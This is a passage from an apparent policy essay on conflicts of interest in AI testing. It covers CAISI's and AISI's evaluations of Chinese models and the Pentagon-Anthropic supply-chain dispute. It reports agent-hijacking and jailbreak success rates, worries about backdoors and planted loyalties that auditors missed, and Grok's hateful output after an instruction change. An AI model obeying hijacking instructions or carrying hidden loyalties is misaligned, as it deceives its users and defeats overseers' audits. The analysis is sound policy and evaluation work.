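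It does not strictly rule out Felten's example, since a billion tries would be more than enough to find a one-in-a-million weakness. But outside mathematicians would have had to miss a weakness that common for over 25 years. The procedure also produces roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda could not find out why the rest were skipped. Owen (2026) adds in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that most of the curves' base points, where calculations on them start, are still unexplained. Even so, the curves are probably sound, and Valsorda now recommends them over Curve25519, a popular alternative that Bernstein designed.

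Before 2013, an outsider had similar grounds for suspecting Dual_EC_DRBG and the curves, because in each case the NSA had supplied unexplained numbers and NIST had vouched for them. The suspicion was well founded for Dual_EC_DRBG but probably not for the curves. Valsorda thinks the speculation about the curves did harm by undermining confidence in good encryption. NIST could have avoided that speculation by generating the curves' seeds itself in public.

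It was also partly luck that anyone could prove the NSA's innocence. Anthropic's model could trace the seeds because they came from a simple function with a guessable starting point. If the NSA had chosen the seeds by rolling dice, they would have been just as innocent, but nobody could ever have proved it. The proof came just as organisations are preparing to replace these curves with encryption that can resist quantum computers.

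### Numbers with nothing up their sleeve

Cryptographers have a partial remedy called "nothing up my sleeve" numbers. When a design needs an arbitrary number, the designer takes it from a source with no plausible hidden purpose, such as the digits of pi. In 2005, a group called Brainpool used the mathematical constants pi and *e* to generate its own elliptic curves.

This would have worked very well for Dual_EC_DRBG. If the NSA had derived Q from the digits of pi, it would have had no practical way to find d, however many versions it tried. It works less well for the curves themselves, because someone who knows of a secret weakness can keep trying innocent-looking recipes until one produces a weak curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) analyses an authority that does this, using whatever justification the public will accept. The designer has to choose a constant, the number of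 digits to take, a scrambling function and so on. Six such choices with ten reasonable options each would give a million possible curves, enough to find Felten's one-in-a-million weakness.

Felten's proposed public ceremony deals with this better. NIST would fix the recipe first and then draw the seed at random in front of witnesses, so nobody could adjust either to suit the other.

### Open competitions

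A competition goes further by opening the whole design to outsiders. NIST chose DES's successor, AES, this way. It invited proposals from around the world, let cryptographers attack them in public and in 2000 selected a design by two Belgians. It later ran another competition for SHA-3, a standard for turning data into a short fingerprint. Lipner called the two competitions examples of best practice and said they were widely seen as fair. This is partly because entrants who want to win have a motive to find flaws in their rivals' designs. The NSA can still give advice, but NIST can compare it with advice from many other experts.

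Competitions are slow and expensive, as NIST pointed out in its reply to the committee. They also need designs that anyone can study, which would be hard to arrange for a confidential AI test. And they can't expose an attack known only to an intelligence agency. The NSA understood the attack that DES's new S-boxes resisted, years before academics discovered it, and an agency with a similar lead today could watch a design it knew how to break win a competition.

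Public reviewers can also miss weaknesses. In 2022 NIST asked for more digital signature schemes that could resist quantum computers. One of the entries, HAWK, got through two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then helped find a better attack on it. The reviewers had missed this attack, but because HAWK's design was public, researchers outside the competition could find it while NIST was still deciding whether to adopt the scheme.

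## When a state tests a rival's models

Entrants in NIST's encryption competitions look for flaws in each other's designs, and the public benefits because anyone can check whether an attack works. A government that tests a rival country's AI model also has a motive to find flaws, but outsiders often can't repeat its tests.

A state that wants its own models judged safe has reason to want a bad verdict on a rival's. If American officials find a Chinese model weak, American companies may sell more of theirs. If the officials find it unsafe or politically biased, they have grounds to restrict it. A damning report on a rival therefore lacks the credibility of an admission against interest. But officials who want tighter controls on chip exports would like to hear that Chinese models are catching up.

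The American evaluator has a mandate to serve U.S. interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" AI systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The office also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on test methods. Its measurements may still be accurate, but readers have good reason to check its methods.

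### DeepSeek and the commerce secretary

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, as the office was then called, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to study Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. It reported that:

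- the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model
- one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance
- R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in its work, an attack called agent hijacking
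- R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models
- DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said in the same release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements don't fully support either claim. In a table that CAISI published that December, V3.1 outscored gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with public weights, on six of eight benchmarks. V3.1 also came within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The American lead was large in hacking, where GPT-5 solved 73.5% of one set of tasks and V3.1 solved 40%. All three foreign models came from one Chinese company, so the tests provided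 no evidence about French or Canadian ones.

The department also controlled when the results came out. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that the office tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed in the Commerce Department for months. The delay was probably due to indecisive leaders, as the essay says, rather than suppression. But downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the report, so anyone who needed a warning about R1 got it late.

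### The later reports

CAISI later tested newer Chinese models and described the results in drier language. Its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 carry no statement from a minister. When CAISI and AISI published their joint report on Kimi K3, Lutnick said, accurately, that the model still trailed America's leading ones.

| Published | Chinese model | Main finding | A result in the model's favour |
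|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones | Top score among seven models on one maths test |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 | No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded |
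| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Well below the best American models at hacking | Completed a whole simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts |

The right-hand column is some evidence that CAISI's work is honest. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, and seven months later it published the opposite result for V4.

The testers also tried to let the Chinese models perform well. For V4, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results and used DeepSeek's recommended settings. It gave the models the same token budgets and agent software, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was running properly. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave GLM-5.2 a maths prompt written by its developer, Z.ai, because the model scored 5–10% lower without it, although they could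 have left the prompt out without anyone noticing.

The "8 months" comes from a statistical method designed for school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and sets the odds of success at e^(θ − δ). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 to be about level with GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

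DeepSeek's own report had put V4 level with American models only about two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's results V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three maths benchmarks and one of the two science ones. It fell far behind on three others:

- ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where it scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63%
- PortBench, CAISI's test of moving software between programming languages, where it scored 44% to 60%
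- CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking test, where it scored 32% to 46%, although CAISI estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks.

The first two use unpublished questions, which probably makes them better tests but also prevents DeepSeek from checking the results that hurt it most. The GLM-5.2 report two months later left out ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gave no reason, but an office looking for bad news about China would probably have kept a test on which a Chinese model had done badly.

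### What the critics got right

The DeepSeek report drew the angriest response. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes open models without the usual refusals and so has a stake in the argument, but some of the objections are good. CAISI's later reports don't mention Hartford, but they address several of the same points.

Hartford asked why CAISI had not tested more open models, such as Llama and Mistral. Open models often have fewer safety layers, so CAISI might have measured a difference between open and closed models and presented it as one between Chinese and American models. Hartford overlooked gpt-oss, an open American model that CAISI did test, but one model is too little for a good comparison. MeriTalk (2025) noted that CAISI also left out xAI's Grok, an American model with a record of misinformation and hateful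 language. Including Grok might have made the American models look less well behaved. The GLM-5.2 result later strengthened Hartford's case by showing that a Chinese open model could resist the hijacking attacks that had defeated DeepSeek's models.

The second complaint was that CAISI's warnings blurred two ways of using DeepSeek. Anyone who types into DeepSeek's app sends their words to servers in China, while a company that downloads the weights can run the model without sending data to anyone. Lutnick warned against "allowing our adversaries to control AI" in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, but that warning fits the app much better than the download. CAISI was clearer in the GLM-5.2 report. It explained that it had downloaded the weights and had not queried Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, and it warned that tests of those services might give different results.

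A rival's model would probably give different answers depending on how the tester accesses it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to several models. R1's answers diverged from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from Amazon's hosted version of R1 did not. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Taiwan's status, one Chinese service returned an error for the question "Is Taiwan a country?", a filter that a tester running downloaded weights would not encounter.

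CAISI had the filters on American models switched off when it measured ability, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. When it measured safeguards, it had those filters switched back on but ran the Chinese models with no added filters, as a company hosting them itself would. This comparison is fair for a business choosing between downloading GLM-5.2 and paying for Claude, but it doesn't reliably show whether Z.ai or Anthropic trained the better-behaved model, because only Anthropic's was tested with added filters.

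Hartford's strongest point is that CAISI measured how often models, including American ones, repeat the Chinese Communist Party's views, but didn't test whether American models repeat the US government's. The results therefore can't show whether Chinese models repeat their government's views more than American models repeat theirs.

There is a case for testing Chinese models this way, because Chinese law requires censorship and political training may have effects outside politics. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when the prompt touched on subjects the Party considers sensitive. That is a security problem whatever one thinks of the politics. But the essay overstates CAISI's findings when it says they show Party alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin.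 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, much like R1-0528, but only 7% in English, where it was less censored than R1-0528.

By the summer of 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing political results, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on them. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August asking whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The letter did not ask for similar tests of American models, so pressure for one-sided testing comes from Congress and both parties.

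### Which results hold up elsewhere

Outsiders have confirmed the broad political finding several times. China Media Project (2025) cites data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai in which R1-0528 was also the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released by then. CEIAS found that Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, even when the question was about another country. The exact four-to-one ratio comes only from CAISI, since it depends on CAISI's questions.

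The evidence on GLM-5.2's safeguards is more mixed. In a separate test, the nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI also saw no refusals on ten exploit-writing tasks, but it found that the model refused most openly malicious requests, a result more favourable to Z.ai than SaferAI's.

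Nobody outside CAISI can repeat the test in which GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, because CAISI keeps it private. ExploitBench, the test of breaking into Chrome, is public, and Z.ai ran it on its next model, GLM-5.3, but its results are hard to compare with CAISI's. *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes using different agent software from CAISI's and crediting the model with everything it achieved on a task across three revisions. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 also rose from 21.4% in one July report to 24% in NIST's account of the Kimi K3 tests two weeks later, so a gap of two or three points between testers means little.

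### AISI's study of open models

The best outside check on CAISI's hacking results is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two leading open models at the time. They trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier. CAISI had also found the two comparable, using different tasks. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

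AISI then ran each model ten times through the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, allowing 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even when new. The headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on this test.

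Washington and London share intelligence, and CAISI runs its tests on AISI's Inspect software, so Beijing might not count AISI's agreement with CAISI as independent confirmation. But AISI had less reason to want an American victory, and it presented very similar evidence differently. CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, while AISI's compare closed models with open ones, and AISI's report discusses the benefits of open models, such as privacy and low cost, before their risks. Almost the same facts can support "China is behind" or "defenders have a few months to prepare", but only the first would give a minister a reason to claim victory.

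The choice of comparison mattered even more for cost. CAISI ruled out American models that were much more expensive per token, compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, and found V4 anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, the closed model that matched it at hacking. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only CAISI's would think DeepSeek's price advantage was much smaller.

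AISI admits that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't try special techniques to improve their performance. The gap may also have shrunk since. In August Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, saying the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Companies gain from advertising their models' strength, but this warning is at least consistent with the British and American tests.

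### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese organisations also test American models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk assessment of Chinese and American models, using the same tests on both for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and self-replication. The laboratory sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and placed no model in the red zone. That November Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, launched a platform that tracks the risks of models from Chinese, American and European companies.

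Both projects include Chinese models, and neither treats American models as those of an adversary. In that respect they are more even-handed than CAISI's DeepSeek release. But a threshold that no model crosses is convenient for everyone, including the Chinese AI industry, so these reassuring results need as much scrutiny as American warnings.

Chinese testers also have worse access than CAISI. CAISI can download the weights of Chinese models, and American companies switch off their filters for it. A tester in Shanghai has to use the public version of a closed American model with its filters on, and may record a refusal where CAISI would record a successful attack. Chinese results may therefore understate what American models can do, even if the testers try as hard as CAISI's.

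### How to judge whether a test is even-handed

A reader can check a report on a foreign model by asking four things.

1. Did every model do the same tasks? For DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, mostly yes. For Kimi K3, the overall hacking score came from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more, and NIST disclosed this.
2. Did the testers try equally hard to draw out each model's ability? They should report the token budget, the number of attempts, the software, any special prompts and whether filters were on. CAISI's 2026 reports do well here.
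3. Did the state's own models take every test, including the embarrassing ones? CAISI passes on ability and security but fails on politics. It could ask every model about disputes in which Beijing and Washington each have an official line, and score agreement with both.
4. Did the testers release the questions afterwards? CAISI's maths and hacking benchmarks are public, but PortBench, the hijacking test and the safeguard questions are not.

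The evaluator can keep its questions secret from developers during testing and meet the fourth demand later. Before testing, it could publish a short fingerprint of the whole question set, made with a standard such as SHA-3. Once the questions were too old or too easy to be useful, it could release them, and anyone could recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the evaluator had not swapped questions after seeing the scores. DeepSeek could then run the old questions itself. This wouldn't work for questions about making a biological weapon, which no responsible evaluator would publish, so a foreign reader would still have to trust those results or find an inspector whom both governments accept.

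## When the state is also a military customer

A government can misjudge its own companies' models as well as a rival's. Buying models for its armed forces gives it reasons to be too lenient or too harsh. If it badly needs a supplier, it may weaken the tests or rush them. It may also call a supplier a security risk to win a dispute with it. Evidence of both has emerged in the United States since 2025.

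### What the armed forces are buying

In July 2025 the Pentagon hired four leading AI developers, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, to adapt their models for national security work, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements were each worth up to $200 million over two years.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy the following January. In it, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. One of the strategy's seven lead projects will use AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok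 and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" that would use AI to connect sensors to weapons by 2027. The government promised more than £1 billion for it. The review also recommended spending at least 10% of the equipment budget on new technologies. That September the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir, an American software company, to develop AI for military planning and targeting.

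Two months before the Palantir deal, the British government signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI that covered both what the government might buy and what it would test. The memorandum listed defence and security among the areas where ministries might use OpenAI's models, and included a promise that the company would share more technical information with AISI.

In Chinese military doctrine, future warfare will be "intelligentised", with AI speeding up decisions and directing unmanned weapons. In October 2025 the Communist Party called for faster progress towards this in its proposals for the next five-year plan. A month later, the government urged caution in the military use of AI in a white paper on arms control. Reuters reported that autumn that about a dozen Chinese military tenders had mentioned DeepSeek. The company, whose models CAISI tested as those of an adversary, therefore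 also has a military customer at home.

### Why a customer might hurry

An army wants to find a model's faults, but it also wants the model soon, particularly if it thinks an enemy isn't waiting. Hegseth's strategy favors speed, telling the armed forces to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they slow the use of AI. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. New models should reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet this deadline will be a main criterion for future purchases.

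Thirty days is a short time to test a model, since AISI can need longer when a model's abilities jump. A military tester must also find out how the model behaves inside a particular system, with classified data and a tired operator. The Pentagon could still test carefully if it had early access and started before the release. But the deadline means that a tester who asks for another month costs the supplier a sale and holds up the secretary's programme.

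Dependence on one supplier makes it even harder to act on a bad result. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He was worried about falling behind if that model stopped improving. An army with only one model would also be in a very difficult position if it discovered that the model was unsafe.

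A safety evaluator worries when a model answers harmful requests, but a military customer may want it to refuse less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that it got one.

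There can be good reasons to want a model that refuses less. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the public version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. Soldiers also have legitimate questions about explosives. But a model that refuses less needs its own safety tests, because good results for the public version won't apply to it.

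### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what went wrong is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's military terms were looser than its public ones, and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two uses they prohibited were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor enforce the limits technically.

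In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

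The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight within the law and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

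On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what the country needs. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

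Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said that "I think we are very close here."

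Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. The table draws on the California order and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
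| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI |

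The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so only one of the two labels still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not responded by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

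Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by 10 September.

### What the label rested on

The government applied the label "supply-chain risk," which sounds like the result of a security test. Its whole rationale, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before such a label is applied, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering.

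In his memorandum, he warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors and that Anthropic might disable it during a war. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for use. In its record, the government didn't discuss those tests or explain why they would miss such a fault. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a way into models already in use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

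The appeals court found a better argument for the Pentagon, which is that Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and could build its own views into the next one, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. Lamerton and Roger's experiment with planted loyalties gives this worry some support, since auditors who could study only a model's outputs usually missed them. But OpenAI, Google and xAI train their new versions too, so the argument gives no reason to think the replacements are safer. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity is a reason to test every supplier's models harder.

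The contract dispute set Anthropic apart. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for taking the dispute seriously because an army faces real uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else. The California court agreed that the Pentagon could do so, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. But the uncertainty is a much weaker reason for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

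Normally, a government's warning about its own supplier is especially credible, because the government wants the product to be sound. But a government in a dispute with the supplier may issue a warning whether or not it is true. The warning is then weak evidence of a real risk, just as a "safe" report is weak evidence when the tester has a stake in the result.

Neither ruling depended on an altered test, and nobody has reported that CAISI had a part in the label. The case is therefore evidence about how a military buyer uses security language, and only indirect evidence about CAISI. Anthropic had told its customer, based on its own training and testing, what its model couldn't safely do, as a safety evaluator would want any developer to do. CAISI could have tested the claim about autonomous weapons, but has published nothing on it. The case does make CAISI's job harder, because other companies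 may now hesitate to tell the government about a model's limits. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

### Using Mythos anyway

On 7 April, five weeks after the label, Anthropic announced that selected organisations would use its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in software. It had already briefed senior officials from several agencies. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together, and around that time news outlets reported that the NSA had begun using Mythos.

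The NSA belongs to the department that had just called Mythos's maker a risk to national security. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain it.

Officials probably wanted Mythos for its hacking ability and didn't think the label described the model. Some use of Anthropic's products in April was to be expected, because Lin had suspended Trump's ban in March and the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove them. Looking for software flaws with a model also carries less risk than relying on it in a battle, because a person can check each flaw before acting on it. But an agency that believed Anthropic might poison its models would be unlikely to start using a new one during a removal period.

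Two months later, Executive Order 14409 put the NSA's director in charge of the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. By then, the NSA had reportedly used one of the models most likely to cross it. That experience probably makes its staff better judges of such models. But under the order, an agency that has a use for a model's hacking ability also decides when that ability is dangerous enough for the government to see the model first.

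### The halved test office

The Pentagon addresses the customer's conflict of interest with a separate testing office. In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee realistic tests of major weapons and report to both Congress and the defence secretary. The office doesn't buy anything, so it has no programme of its own to protect.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut this office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and said it would damage oversight of the military.

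The contracts with the four AI developers followed less than two months later. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon had spent on those awards. She argued that the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems, and that the cut was a sign of faster adoption without checks that had existed since the 1980s. She pointed to Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions, as proof that a company can easily push a model towards a particular view.

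Khlaaf's last point is close to what Michael later wrote about Anthropic, but she wanted independent testing of every supplier. Hegseth cut the test office, then excluded one supplier and brought in others, including xAI. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to run Grok on classified and unclassified networks.

The cut doesn't prove that the Pentagon skipped a test of any AI model. The army, navy and air force have their own testers, and the California court's account shows that Claude underwent some evaluation before use. Khlaaf was judging from public information, and research contracts don't always need a full assessment at the start. But about half as many people now check the armed forces' own testing, while the number of AI systems is growing. The strategy described testing as a "blocker" eight months after the cut,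 so the smaller office had evidently not satisfied the secretary.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the problem to who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, who thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Starr was a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have used talk of an arms race with China to avoid such a public decision and lower the standards for military AI.

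Hegseth's strategy is what they feared, since it ranks the risks of delay above those of imperfect alignment and sets no limit on how much alignment risk is acceptable. But they mostly blame the companies, and here a cabinet member made the choice. In the dispute over Claude, the company was the side that wanted a stricter limit.

### What civilian tests and AI laws leave out

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart has published a test of a military AI system. Their staff may help with secret tests, since the American office works with the NSA and AISI works with the defence laboratory Dstl. Their published tests cover general models, mostly in the form that a company or an ordinary customer would use.

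The military version of a model can be quite different from the commercial one. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. A general would therefore learn little about Claude Gov from AISI's results on the commercial safeguards, though results on the model's underlying abilities should transfer better.

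A model is also only one part of a military system. An agent that helps choose targets depends on its sensors, the databases it searches and how much time an officer has to question its advice. It might fail because of an outdated map even if the model had passed every civilian test.

The main new AI laws don't fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If someone later uses such a system for ordinary policing, the Act applies. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain and the United States both signed in September 2024, does not cover national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities comply with international law.

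The European law exempts military AI only if it is used exclusively for military purposes. A company that sells the same model to banks and to an army must therefore still meet the civilian rules for it. If the company makes a separate version for the army, that version can be exempt, even though it may have fewer restrictions and more dangerous uses.

### Should the military test its own AI?

There is a respectable reason for the exemptions. According to the AI Act's preamble, international law already governs the use of force and is a better framework for weapons than a product law. Britain, for instance, has a treaty duty to check whether any new weapon would be unlawful. Since November 2024, its defence ministry has also had its own rules for dependable AI, which make named senior officers responsible for how defence organisations use AI.

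Keeping military tests separate from civilian ones protects the civilian evaluator's reputation as well as the army's secrets. Publishing a weapon's failure rate would help the enemy. A civilian evaluator that tested weapons would have to share more secrets with the armed forces, and its staff would end up helping to improve the weapons. If AISI began testing targeting software, Beijing would have much more reason to treat it as part of the British military. Military testers also know things that civilians don't, such as how an enemy jams a sensor and what a crew will do under fire.

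All this supports military testing, but not testing overseen only by the buyer. A targeting system's mistake may kill a family that never agreed to the risk, yet under the present rules such a system is less likely to face an outside check than a bank's chatbot, whose mistake may cost a customer money. Secrecy alone can't justify this difference, because outsiders with security clearances can review secret work, as a civilian safety board does for American nuclear weapons plants.

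The case for separate testing is therefore strongest where the testers are independent of the people who want the system. The Pentagon had such an office but cut it by half. Foreign governments and American voters now have less reason than in 2024 to believe that someone at the Pentagon would stop an unsafe AI system that the defence secretary wanted quickly.

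## Convening other states while competing with them

A government that weakens the testing of its own weapons can still invite other states to discuss AI safety, and they may well accept. A convenor chooses which states to invite, sets the agenda and drafts the closing text. Those states can read the text before they sign it, so they don't have to trust test results they can't check. A convenor therefore needs other states to accept it as a host, but it doesn't have to show that its tests are sound, as an evaluator does. Its military interests can still affect which states it invites and which subjects it leaves off the agenda.

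### The AI summits

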